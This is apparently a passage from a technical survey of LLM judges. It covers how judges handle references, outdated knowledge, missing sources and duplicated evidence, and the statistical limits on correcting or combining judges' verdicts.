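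A developer may not want a judge to follow every reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that some of MT-Bench's reference answers are faulty, and a judge that flagged those would be useful. In this experiment, a judge that resisted a false reference broke its instructions but was factually correct. Resisting a reference does more harm when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is outdated.

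### Facts that have changed

A model's parameters contain nothing about events after its training data ends. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) tests how judges treat such facts by having them decide which claims another model should learn. Claims about invented people stood in for news, because no judge could have learned about those people. To represent facts that had changed, the researchers gave real facts new values and treated those values as true. Half of the claims had a trusted source available, and the prompt stated that any source shown to the judge was correct.

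| Share of claims accepted | phi4 (14 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| True claims about invented people, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True claims about invented people, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Changed facts, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Changed facts, no source | 4% | 1% |
| False claims about real facts | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When claims came with a source, phi4 accepted nearly all of those on which it had no earlier belief, but fewer than a third of those that contradicted an earlier belief. A judge can therefore keep its earlier belief even when its prompt contains new information that contradicts it.

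Rejecting every unsourced claim about an unknown person is a cautious policy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, did almost the same. It approved about 1% of the lies, and the true claims it rejected were almost exactly those without a source. But if a developer treats such rejections as factual errors in the answers, the judge will penalise answers for being recent.

This study used invented changes from CounterFact, a dataset that includes facts such as a person's native language. Such facts hardly ever change, so a judge had some reason to doubt the source. Judges may more readily accept a more common kind of change, such as a new prime minister.

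General knowledge can settle some claims about recent events. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tests GPT-4o-mini on 800 false claims about eight events that took place after the model's training data ended. The model gave a verdict on each claim and named its basis. For four events, including the Paris Olympics, it reported no reliable basis for 55–63% of the claims, compared with only 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum. Conspiracy theories about the Forum are older than that year's meeting, so the model could reject a claim about implanted microchips without information about what happened there. These figures depend on the model's own account of its reasons, which may be inaccurate.

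### An incomplete record of changes

One remedy for outdated knowledge is to give the judge a record of what has replaced what. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as numbered documents, along with an index of which new document replaces which old one. They chose 48 replacements and asked which document specified a given technology on a given date. Each faulty answer cited a document that was no longer in force on that date.

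The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, except for any sentences in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. When the prompt also contained a line from the correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all of them.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. These are the numbers of those 24 faults that each judge caught:

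| Judge | No record | Record line: "in force" | Record line: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For these faults, an incomplete record was worse than no record. The judges missed many of them even when the line contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. Every judge also did worse with the record than without it when the researchers deleted a different random half.

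With the warning, three judges again caught most of the cases they had started to miss, but false alarms also returned. With no record, GPT-5.5 wrongly said that 8 of 48 documents had been replaced when a newer document had only updated them. It made none of these mistakes when shown the record, but 8 again when the warning was added. The warning therefore seems to have made the judge go back to comparing the texts, without helping it decide when to trust the record.

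The judges left some faults unreported because the reply format had no option for reporting a conflict between the record and the texts. When the researchers added one, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 faults, while the other judges each used it at most three times.

The judges in this study followed the record, while many of those in *Judging Against the Reference* resisted false references. A likely reason is that models have firmer beliefs about basic science, because they were trained on a great deal of text about it, but may have no firm belief about which internet standard is current. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

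### Judging without the source

A judge cannot tell whether an answer agrees with a document it has not seen. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example in which someone asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. The reply was careful and fluent, and a judge that saw only the reply found no error in three separate runs. When the prompt included the passages, the judge flagged the reply, because one passage gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

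The researchers tested three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565–0.587 without the document and 0.775–0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but every judge did far worse without the document than any judge did with it.

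Kumar and colleagues relate this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem about information that is missing from an input. They also acknowledge that three judges with similar scores do not establish an upper limit. The result is weak evidence about judges' factual knowledge, because the labels record whether the document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A true claim counts as unsupported if the document doesn't mention it, so a judge without the document has to guess what it contains.

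How much the source helps also depends on the task. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on conversations from HaluEval, a set of correct and deliberately false texts, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge could not make good use of such long sources.

The judge may need only a small part of the source. On a set of answers based on retrieved passages, the researchers showed it only the three sentences closest to each claim, which came to 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when given the whole source, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. A developer who doesn't know which passage matters can also include extra material, since adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the source reduced the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 points.

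The judge made many more false complaints when it was shown the wrong source than when it was shown none. It made an average of 7.5 false complaints about each error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source and 20.9 with a source that belonged to another answer.

### When a reference answer does harm

Many developers already have a good answer for each test question and may be tempted to show it to the judge in place of the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this with news summaries, where the judge looked for sentences that misreported the article, and with short factual questions from HaluEval. These are Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracies:

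| Extra material in the prompt | News summaries | Short factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

Adding the reference summaries undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the article, although the summaries were correct. Summaries of the same article can leave out different facts, and a judge that relies on the reference will call a sentence unsupported if the reference omits its content, even if the sentence is true to the article. The judge flagged 31% of correct sentences when shown the article alone, 85% when shown the reference alone, and 70% when shown both. Two further runs gave nearly the same balanced accuracies for both conditions that included a reference.

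A short factual question usually has one right answer, so the reference contains everything the judge needs. *No Free Labels*, by Krumdick and colleagues, also reports a large benefit from expert references. Part of the gain on HaluEval occurs because correct answers there repeat the reference. Repetition doesn't as easily explain why the judge also found slightly more of the false answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the source (85.0%).

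The summary result comes from one dataset and one judge, but it gives developers a reason to test a reference before adding it to a prompt, particularly for tasks with many acceptable answers.

### Acting on an uninformed judge's feedback

Developers often send a judge's criticism back to the model that wrote the answer and have it revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, whose requests contain constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, wrote 1,080 responses and revised them after one round of feedback. A program then counted how many of the 1,664 constraints the revisions met.

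| Feedback | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% |
| From a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the request | 88% |
| A correct list of the constraints the response had failed | 90% |

When the writers revised using the uninformed judge's feedback, they fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. When they were simply told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the writers broke the other 146 while editing something else.

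When the researchers repeated the process on 300 of the responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round and to 68.3% after three.

In practice, a judge can usually see at least some of the request. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request without the constraints, as if a developer had put them in separate instructions. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points.

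The results on two other tasks were less clear:

| | Short factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 77% | 88% |
| Uninformed judge | 73% | 85% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge | 78% | 86% |

On arithmetic, an instruction to revise without any feedback did far more harm than the uninformed judge's feedback. Llama 3.1 8B, the only writer in these two tests, changed many correct solutions, apparently because the instruction implied that they were wrong. IFEval was the only test where uninformed feedback was clearly worse than no feedback. Stronger writers might also ignore more of the false complaints.

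The effect of informed feedback depended on which model gave it. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the feedback in these tables. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it, informed feedback raised the share of correct factual answers by nearly 16 percentage points and the share of correct arithmetic solutions by nearly 6. Uninformed feedback from Claude again left the writers below their starting point on all three tasks.

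Kumar and colleagues derived many of their predictions from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. They wrote down 83 testable clauses before the experiments and tested 81. Only 32 met the thresholds they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction, and most of the quantitative predictions from the theory failed. The experiments are useful as measurements but give the theory little support.

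### Checking an answer claim by claim

When a developer has no source document, a judge can look for evidence itself. This is hard with long answers, because one answer may contain dozens of facts, some true and some false. *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) splits an answer into short claims that each state one fact, checks each claim against Wikipedia, and uses the share of supported claims as the score. Human raters using this method on biographies written by ChatGPT found support for only 58% of the claims. The researchers then built an automatic version, in which a program retrieves Wikipedia passages and a language model checks each claim against them.

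In *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Their method, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into individual claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with a name.
3. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.
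4. It writes search queries for each remaining claim, reads the results and decides whether they support the claim.

For example, the first of the two replies about the *World Economic Outlook* says that the World Bank publishes the report, that it draws on the bank's economists, and that it covers growth, inflation and trade. A search should support only the last three of these five claims, so the reply's precision is 3/5 = 0.6. The other reply, "The IMF", makes one true claim, so its precision is 1.

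Precision alone favours short answers, because a model can avoid errors by saying little. Wei and colleagues therefore also measure recall against K, the number of supported facts that a reader would want. With S supported claims and N unsupported ones, the score is

precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If K is 5, the World Bank reply scores 0.60 and the IMF reply scores 0.33, so the wrong answer scores higher. If K is 1, they score 0.75 and 1. The measure works for long answers in which every fact matters about equally. For a question with one answer, the score can fail to show that the answer is wrong.

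Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human raters on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE could find evidence that the raters, who worked from Wikipedia, were not supposed to use, so this result doesn't mean that SAFE reads better than people do.

### What search adds to a judge

Judges that compare two answers can use the same method. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first uses a language model to identify which tools might help evaluate each answer. The system can check facts with a version of SAFE, run code, or check calculations. A model then uses the results to choose the better answer. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge.

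To test fact-checking, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write pairs of long factual answers and then put errors into one answer of each pair. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o chose the answer without the added errors was:

| GPT-4o's prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request to pick the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| Detailed instructions, including to write its own answer first | 78% | 80% |

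Search helped a lot with the simple prompt but very little with the detailed one. The detailed prompt alone achieved most of the improvement that search had brought to the simple prompt, which suggests that GPT-4o had already learned many of the facts but did not use them when given only a simple instruction. Similarly, Song and colleagues found that Claude mentioned China's ban on for-profit tutoring only after a prompt called for expert knowledge. Testing search only with a poorly prompted judge can therefore exaggerate its value.

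The three human annotators chose the intended answer in about 77% of the pairs, excluding ties. They were not experts, and checking every fact in two long answers is tedious.

Findeis and colleagues found that tools improved judges on many tasks but not all. Ordinary judges already did so well on short answers to questions about common misconceptions that there was little room for tools to improve them. The researchers had to build a separate tool for mathematics because early tests showed that the code-running tool did not transfer well.

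Developers can also train judges to use tools. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes judges that learn to write and run Python programs before giving a verdict. Running a program can check a calculation, but it cannot supply a missing historical fact.

For such facts, *TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) proposes a judge that searches the web instead of using a fixed reference answer. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a similar judge that writes a query, summarises what it finds, considers what is still missing and searches again. *SAGE* reports "substantial to perfect agreement" with human evaluations on several sets of questions.

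They also report that judges without outside evidence accept too many incorrect answers. This seems to conflict with Metales and Grabenheinrich's results, in which judges rejected every unsourced claim about invented people. The difference is probably due to the kind of claim. A model's wrong answer to a real question usually mentions something plausible and familiar, while a judge would recognise nothing in a claim about an invented person.

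### Repeated reports of the same claim

A search can return many pages that all come from one original report and so count as only one source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles and found near-copies in another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most of the copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or licensed content.

The researchers tested whether judges take this into account. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and showed each judge one or more news reports that stated the claim. Without a report, the judges accepted at most 1% of the claims. With reports, the shares accepted were:

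| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies had a large effect on the two small models, which also ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note completely, but without it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, so rewording a false story would have been enough to get it accepted.

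A judge can reasonably accept a news report about an unknown person, and the judges accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as false ones. Their error was treating copies of a report as extra evidence. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of claims with one report and 4% with three copies, so the copies changed its expressed confidence as well as its forced choices.

Developers can make a judge accept fewer false claims by removing copies before it sees the evidence. In a test with claims inserted into real articles, the researchers showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims it accepted fell to 9%, from between 57% and 67%. When a model had rewritten the copies and added invented details, phi4 still accepted 34%. Removing copies also made the judges accept fewer true claims, and it cannot help when several outlets agree to publish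 the same falsehood without copying one another.

### When a judge should search or decline

Running a search for every answer is slow and sometimes unnecessary. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that works from memory when it is confident, searches when it is not, and abstains if it is still unsure, leaving the answer for a person to check.

The method measures uncertainty by the entropy of the judge's verdict. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the verdict "true", and "true" and "false" are the only options, the entropy is

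U = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

It is highest when the two verdicts are equally likely. A judge that gives "true" a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20, and one that gives it 0.60 has an entropy of 0.67. The procedure uses two thresholds, t₁ and t₂:

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. If its entropy is at most t₁, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, the program searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks for a new verdict. If the new entropy is at most t₂, that verdict stands.
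3. Otherwise, the judge declines.

A model's stated probability can be badly wrong, so the researchers set the thresholds with a calibration set of answers whose correct verdicts they knew. For each pair of thresholds, they counted how many verdicts would stand and how many of those were wrong, then used the Clopper–Pearson bound to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. Among the pairs whose bound stayed below the allowed error rate, α, they chose the one that let the most verdicts stand.

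Suppose a pair of thresholds lets 200 verdicts stand and α is 20%. With 30 errors, the observed error rate is 15% and the upper bound at 95% confidence is 19.8%, so the pair is acceptable. With 31 errors, the bound is just above 20% and the pair fails. The gap between 15% and 20% allows for the chance that the calibration set was unusually easy.

The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, at most a fraction α of the verdicts that stand will be wrong. Badshah and colleagues proved this for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but in practice they tried many pairs on the same calibration set, which makes it more likely that one passes by luck. They offer a stricter version that corrects for this. In their main tests, the average error rate stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge, dataset and answering model.

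The guarantee also requires the new answers to resemble those in the calibration set. A developer who calibrates a judge on quiz questions can't rely on the guarantee for medical advice. Search results also change over time, but when the researchers repeated the searches for two datasets about three months later, the error rates remained below the target.

The labels also limit the guarantee. For the main results, a small language model decided whether each answer matched the accepted one, so the guarantee covers disagreement with that model's labels, which may contain errors.

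Search greatly increased the number of verdicts that the judge could give. These are the shares of answers that Qwen3-14B judged when the allowed error rate was 20%:

| Questions | Answers by Qwen3-8B: memory only / with search | Answers by Llama 3.1 70B: memory only / with search |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87% / 100% | 84% / 100% |
| Natural Questions | 14% / 81% | 12% / 51% |
| PopQA | 15% / 100% | 15% / 77% |
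| HotpotQA | 35% / 86% | 24% / 53% |

Memory was enough for most of the trivia questions but not for the other three sets. The larger model's answers were also harder to judge, perhaps because its mistakes were more plausible. In 14–29% of cases, a judge's uncertainty rose after it read the search results, and the second threshold allowed it to decline when the evidence had not settled the question.

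An error rate of 20% is too high for many purposes. When Badshah and colleagues allowed only 5%, Qwen3-14B could judge 21% of Qwen3-8B's answers on TriviaQA and 2% on HotpotQA, even with search. The four judges in the study were small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones should be able to judge more. With judges of this size, a developer who needs 95% of verdicts to be right would have to leave most answers to people.

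## What theory says about the limits of a judge

Some limits on LLM judges can be proved mathematically and apply to any model, as long as certain assumptions hold. Real judges often violate these assumptions, so the limits may not apply to them.

### Correcting a judge's known errors

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a chatbot's answers as correct. A developer who knows how often the judge errs can work out the share that really is correct, without knowing which verdicts are wrong. The calculation needs the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. Every accepted answer is either correct or incorrect, so

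observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.40 accepts 70% of a chatbot's answers, the true rate of correct answers is (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60. As a check, if 60 of 100 answers are correct, the judge accepts 54 of them and 16 of the 40 incorrect ones, for a total of 70.

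Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that uncorrected scores are too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. With the error rates above, uncorrected scores are too high when the true rate is below 80% and too low when it is above 80%.

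The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the answers used to measure them, but it allows the share of correct answers to differ between the two sets. Lee and colleagues found that such a difference biases several alternative methods but not this one.

The main danger is that the error rates differ between the systems being compared. In this example, chatbot B's mistakes are more persuasive than chatbot A's, and the developer corrects both scores with the error rates measured on A:

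| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 50% |
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Observed rate | 70% | 75% |
| Corrected rate | 60% | 70% |

B is worse but appears better, and the correction doubles its false lead because it divides every difference by 0.5. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the general formula for the error that remains after correction:

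error = [true rate × (TPR′ − TPR) + (1 − true rate) × (FPR′ − FPR)] / (TPR − FPR)

TPR′ and FPR′ are the judge's actual rates for the system being judged. For B, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.20. The ranking of two systems reverses when the difference between their errors exceeds the better system's true lead.

Such differences can be large. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of expert-labelled attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites. Three judges recognised 84–88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts but 18–48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore look worse than it is. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the correction never produced the right ranking in 250 trials. This shows how badly the method can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails. When people checked a random sample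 of each agent's attempts, the remaining bias was below 0.003.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict improves accuracy only on cases the judge usually gets right. On cases it usually gets wrong, the majority verdict is wrong even more often than a single one.

### Error rates known only within bounds

Developers usually know a judge's error rates only roughly. If the TPR is between 0.85 and 0.95 and the FPR is between 0.35 and 0.45, an observed rate of 0.70 is compatible with any true rate from 0.50 to 0.70. With this much uncertainty, the judge can't rank two chatbots that are ten points apart, and having it grade more answers doesn't help.

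In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use such bounds to improve an estimate of a failure rate. They combine a small set of responses labelled by both people and a judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. They then find the failure rate that best fits both sets, while keeping the judge's error rates within ranges estimated from the small set. This prevents a few unusual human labels from making the judge look implausibly good or bad.

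In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence increased the reduction to about 30%. These gains are useful but modest, since 10% more human labels would also reduce the squared error by about 9%.

The method can bias the estimate. If the bounds exclude the judge's real error rates, collecting more data does not remove the resulting error, so the method helps most when human labels are scarce. When failures are rare, the share of sound responses that the judge wrongly flags matters most. At a failure rate of 10%, a mistake in that share shifts the estimate nine times as much as an equal mistake in the share of failures caught. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly warns that statistical tests using bounds remain valid if the judge's real error rates lie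 within the bounds, but may otherwise produce too many false positives.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Measuring a judge's error rates takes human labels, which could have been used to measure the chatbot directly. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers from chatbot A, and the judge labels a practically unlimited number. The standard variance formulas give these 95% margins of error for A's true rate of 60%:

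| Use of the 200 human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Measure the chatbot directly and ignore the judge | ±7 points |
| Measure the judge's error rates and correct its verdicts | ±11 points |
| Combine both kinds of information | ±6 points |

The correction alone is worse than having no judge. Lee and colleagues found the same with real data from Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges was accurate enough for corrected verdicts to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval. The correction can still be worthwhile when the human labels come from an older set of answers and so can't measure the new chatbot directly.

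The combined method in the last row is a form of prediction-powered inference. It takes the judge's average verdict on the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the small set, then mixes the result with the plain human average in the best proportion. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method using the same labels has a smaller variance. With unlimited judge verdicts, it multiplies the value of each human label by

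1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. For chatbot A, ρ² is 0.29 and the factor is 1.4, so 200 human labels do the work of 280.

The main theorem states that this factor cannot exceed 2 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. A developer can then save at most half of the human labels.

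An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge no more accurate than the model gives at least 100 wrong verdicts on those answers. In the most favourable case, it flags all 100 incorrect answers and wrongly flags 100 correct ones. Every answer it accepts is then correct, but so are half of the 200 it flags.

The variance x(1 − x), where x is the probability that an answer is correct, measures the uncertainty about that answer. Before the judge's verdict, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After it, the variance is 0 for the 800 accepted answers and 0.25 for the 200 flagged ones, an average of 0.05. Each human label used with the judge is therefore worth 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels used without it. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the same calculation gives 1.98. The factor approaches 2 as the accuracy of both models approaches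 100%, but never exceeds 2. The full proof covers every other way the judge's errors could be distributed, and all of them save fewer labels. For example, a judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time but would save no labels.

The theorem also limits the simpler correction. By the variance formulas, corrected verdicts alone give a lower-variance estimate than human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. The theorem rules out a ρ² that high for a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

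The bound applies to unbiased methods that use right-or-wrong labels on randomly sampled answers. It doesn't cover the method of Shen and colleagues, which allows some bias. The twofold limit still holds for a judge that reports probabilities instead of verdicts when the developer uses prediction-powered inference. More accurate judges can exceed it, and one that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the evaluated model could save up to seven-eighths of the labels.

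The accuracy condition is most likely to hold when an older model judges a new and stronger one. It may fail when checking is easier than answering, as Davidson and colleagues found for moderately well-documented facts, or when the judge has a verified reference answer. In tests by Dorner and colleagues, the factor often stayed below the limit of 2 even in favourable cases. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it was below 2 for all six models. On MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

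When there are no human labels, a judge weaker than the models it evaluates can even reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of true/false questions correctly, and two stronger models get all of those right plus some others, for totals of 85% and 90%. If the judge's answers are the answer key, the first model scores 95%, because it agrees with the judge on the 80% that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong. The second model is more accurate but scores 90%, because it shares the judge's errors on only 10% of the questions.

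### What a judge cannot get from its prompt

Human labels can reveal a judge's average error, but they can't make its individual verdicts better informed. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits how well informed a verdict can be. Let T be the truth about an answer, D the text in the judge's prompt and V the verdict. If the truth can affect the verdict only through the text, then

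I(T; V) ≤ I(T; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a text can't add information about the truth that the text doesn't contain.

Suppose an assistant tells a user, "Your meeting is at 3 pm", and a judge sees only this reply. If the user's calendar shows 3 pm in half of such cases and 4 pm in the other half, any judge will be right half the time. A larger model will do no better, because its prompt is the same in both cases.

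The inequality is less restrictive for a claim about who publishes the *World Economic Outlook*. The judge's training text contained that fact, so the truth can reach the verdict through the model's parameters as well as through the prompt. Kumar and colleagues call world knowledge a second channel, though "a partial and unreliable one". If W stands for the parameters, the limit becomes

I(T; V) ≤ I(T; D) + I(T; W | D)

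The last term is the information that the parameters add to what is already in the prompt. It can be large for well-documented facts, but it is zero for an ordinary private calendar entry and usually small for events after the training data ends. World knowledge is therefore a second input to the judge, which is consistent with the theorem, and the parameters can't contain more information about a fact than the training process supplied. Reasoning before the verdict can't increase the total information, though it can help a model use more of what it has stored.

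The inequality sets only an upper limit, and we can't predict from it how close a judge will come to that limit. Only experiments such as those of Kumar and colleagues can show how much a judge gains from seeing the source.

### When the judge shares the answer's mistake

The second channel is also less useful when the judge and the writer of the answer learned the same falsehood. A simple model shows the effect. A judge has to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. It knows the correct one with probability p and otherwise guesses, so its accuracy is

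p + (1 − p) / 2

If p is 0.6, accuracy is 0.80. Now suppose that in a share s of the cases it doesn't know, the judge holds the same false belief as the incorrect answer. It always chooses wrongly in those cases, and its accuracy falls to

p + (1 − p)(1 − s) / 2

With s at 0.5, accuracy is 0.70. Out of 100 pairs, the judge has the knowledge to decide 60, picks at random on 20 and gets 10 of those right, and is misled on the other 20. At the same s, a judge with the knowledge to decide fewer than a third of the pairs would do worse than a coin toss.

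The model's assumption that a judge without the answer has no useful information is too pessimistic. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o still chose the correct response about 65% of the time on questions it had answered wrongly itself, so partial knowledge can outweigh shared errors.

Shared errors are nonetheless common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. If all the excess came from shared false beliefs, those beliefs would account for about 40% of the joint errors. Some of the excess may instead come from wrong options that any unsure model is likely to pick.

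Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies built them. So as models improve, they make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder for another model to catch.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge given both an answer and its reasoning may do better than a fixed key. But if it accepts mistakes from related models more readily, its false positive rate differs between systems, and the standard correction then fails.

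### Panels of judges

Developers often use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. This works well if the errors are independent. In the example above, each judge is right on 70 of 100 pairs. If all the judges share the false belief on the same 20 pairs and err independently on the other 80, a majority vote gives these results:

| Number of judges | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with 20 shared errors |
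|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |

A small panel still helps, but no number of judges can bring this panel above 80%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem with nine models from seven families. The study estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth by

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On MNLI, where judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, φ was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. The panel did no better than its best member on three of the four datasets, and only marginally better on the fourth:

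| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because a developer without human labels wouldn't know which judge is best. Kohli notes that an earlier study by Verga and colleagues (2024) found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges. The two results are compatible because a panel can beat a typical judge and still lose to the best one.

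The first three datasets are also weak tests of factual knowledge, because their correct labels are the majority views of 100 people and many items are ambiguous. On MNLI, half of the errors made by all nine judges came from calling a pair of sentences contradictory when most people did not. The models may apply that label more broadly than people do. The similar correlation on RewardBench, 0.44, is better evidence that the problem extends beyond this task.

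Judges are more likely to be right when they all agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they made errors independently. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were right 90.9% of the time. When at least one disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never have been unanimously wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges repeated 55.8% of another judge's errors on medical answers from HealthBench, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

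Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim:

joint error = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each judge accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept a given false claim 4% of the time. This rises to 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26 and to 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36.

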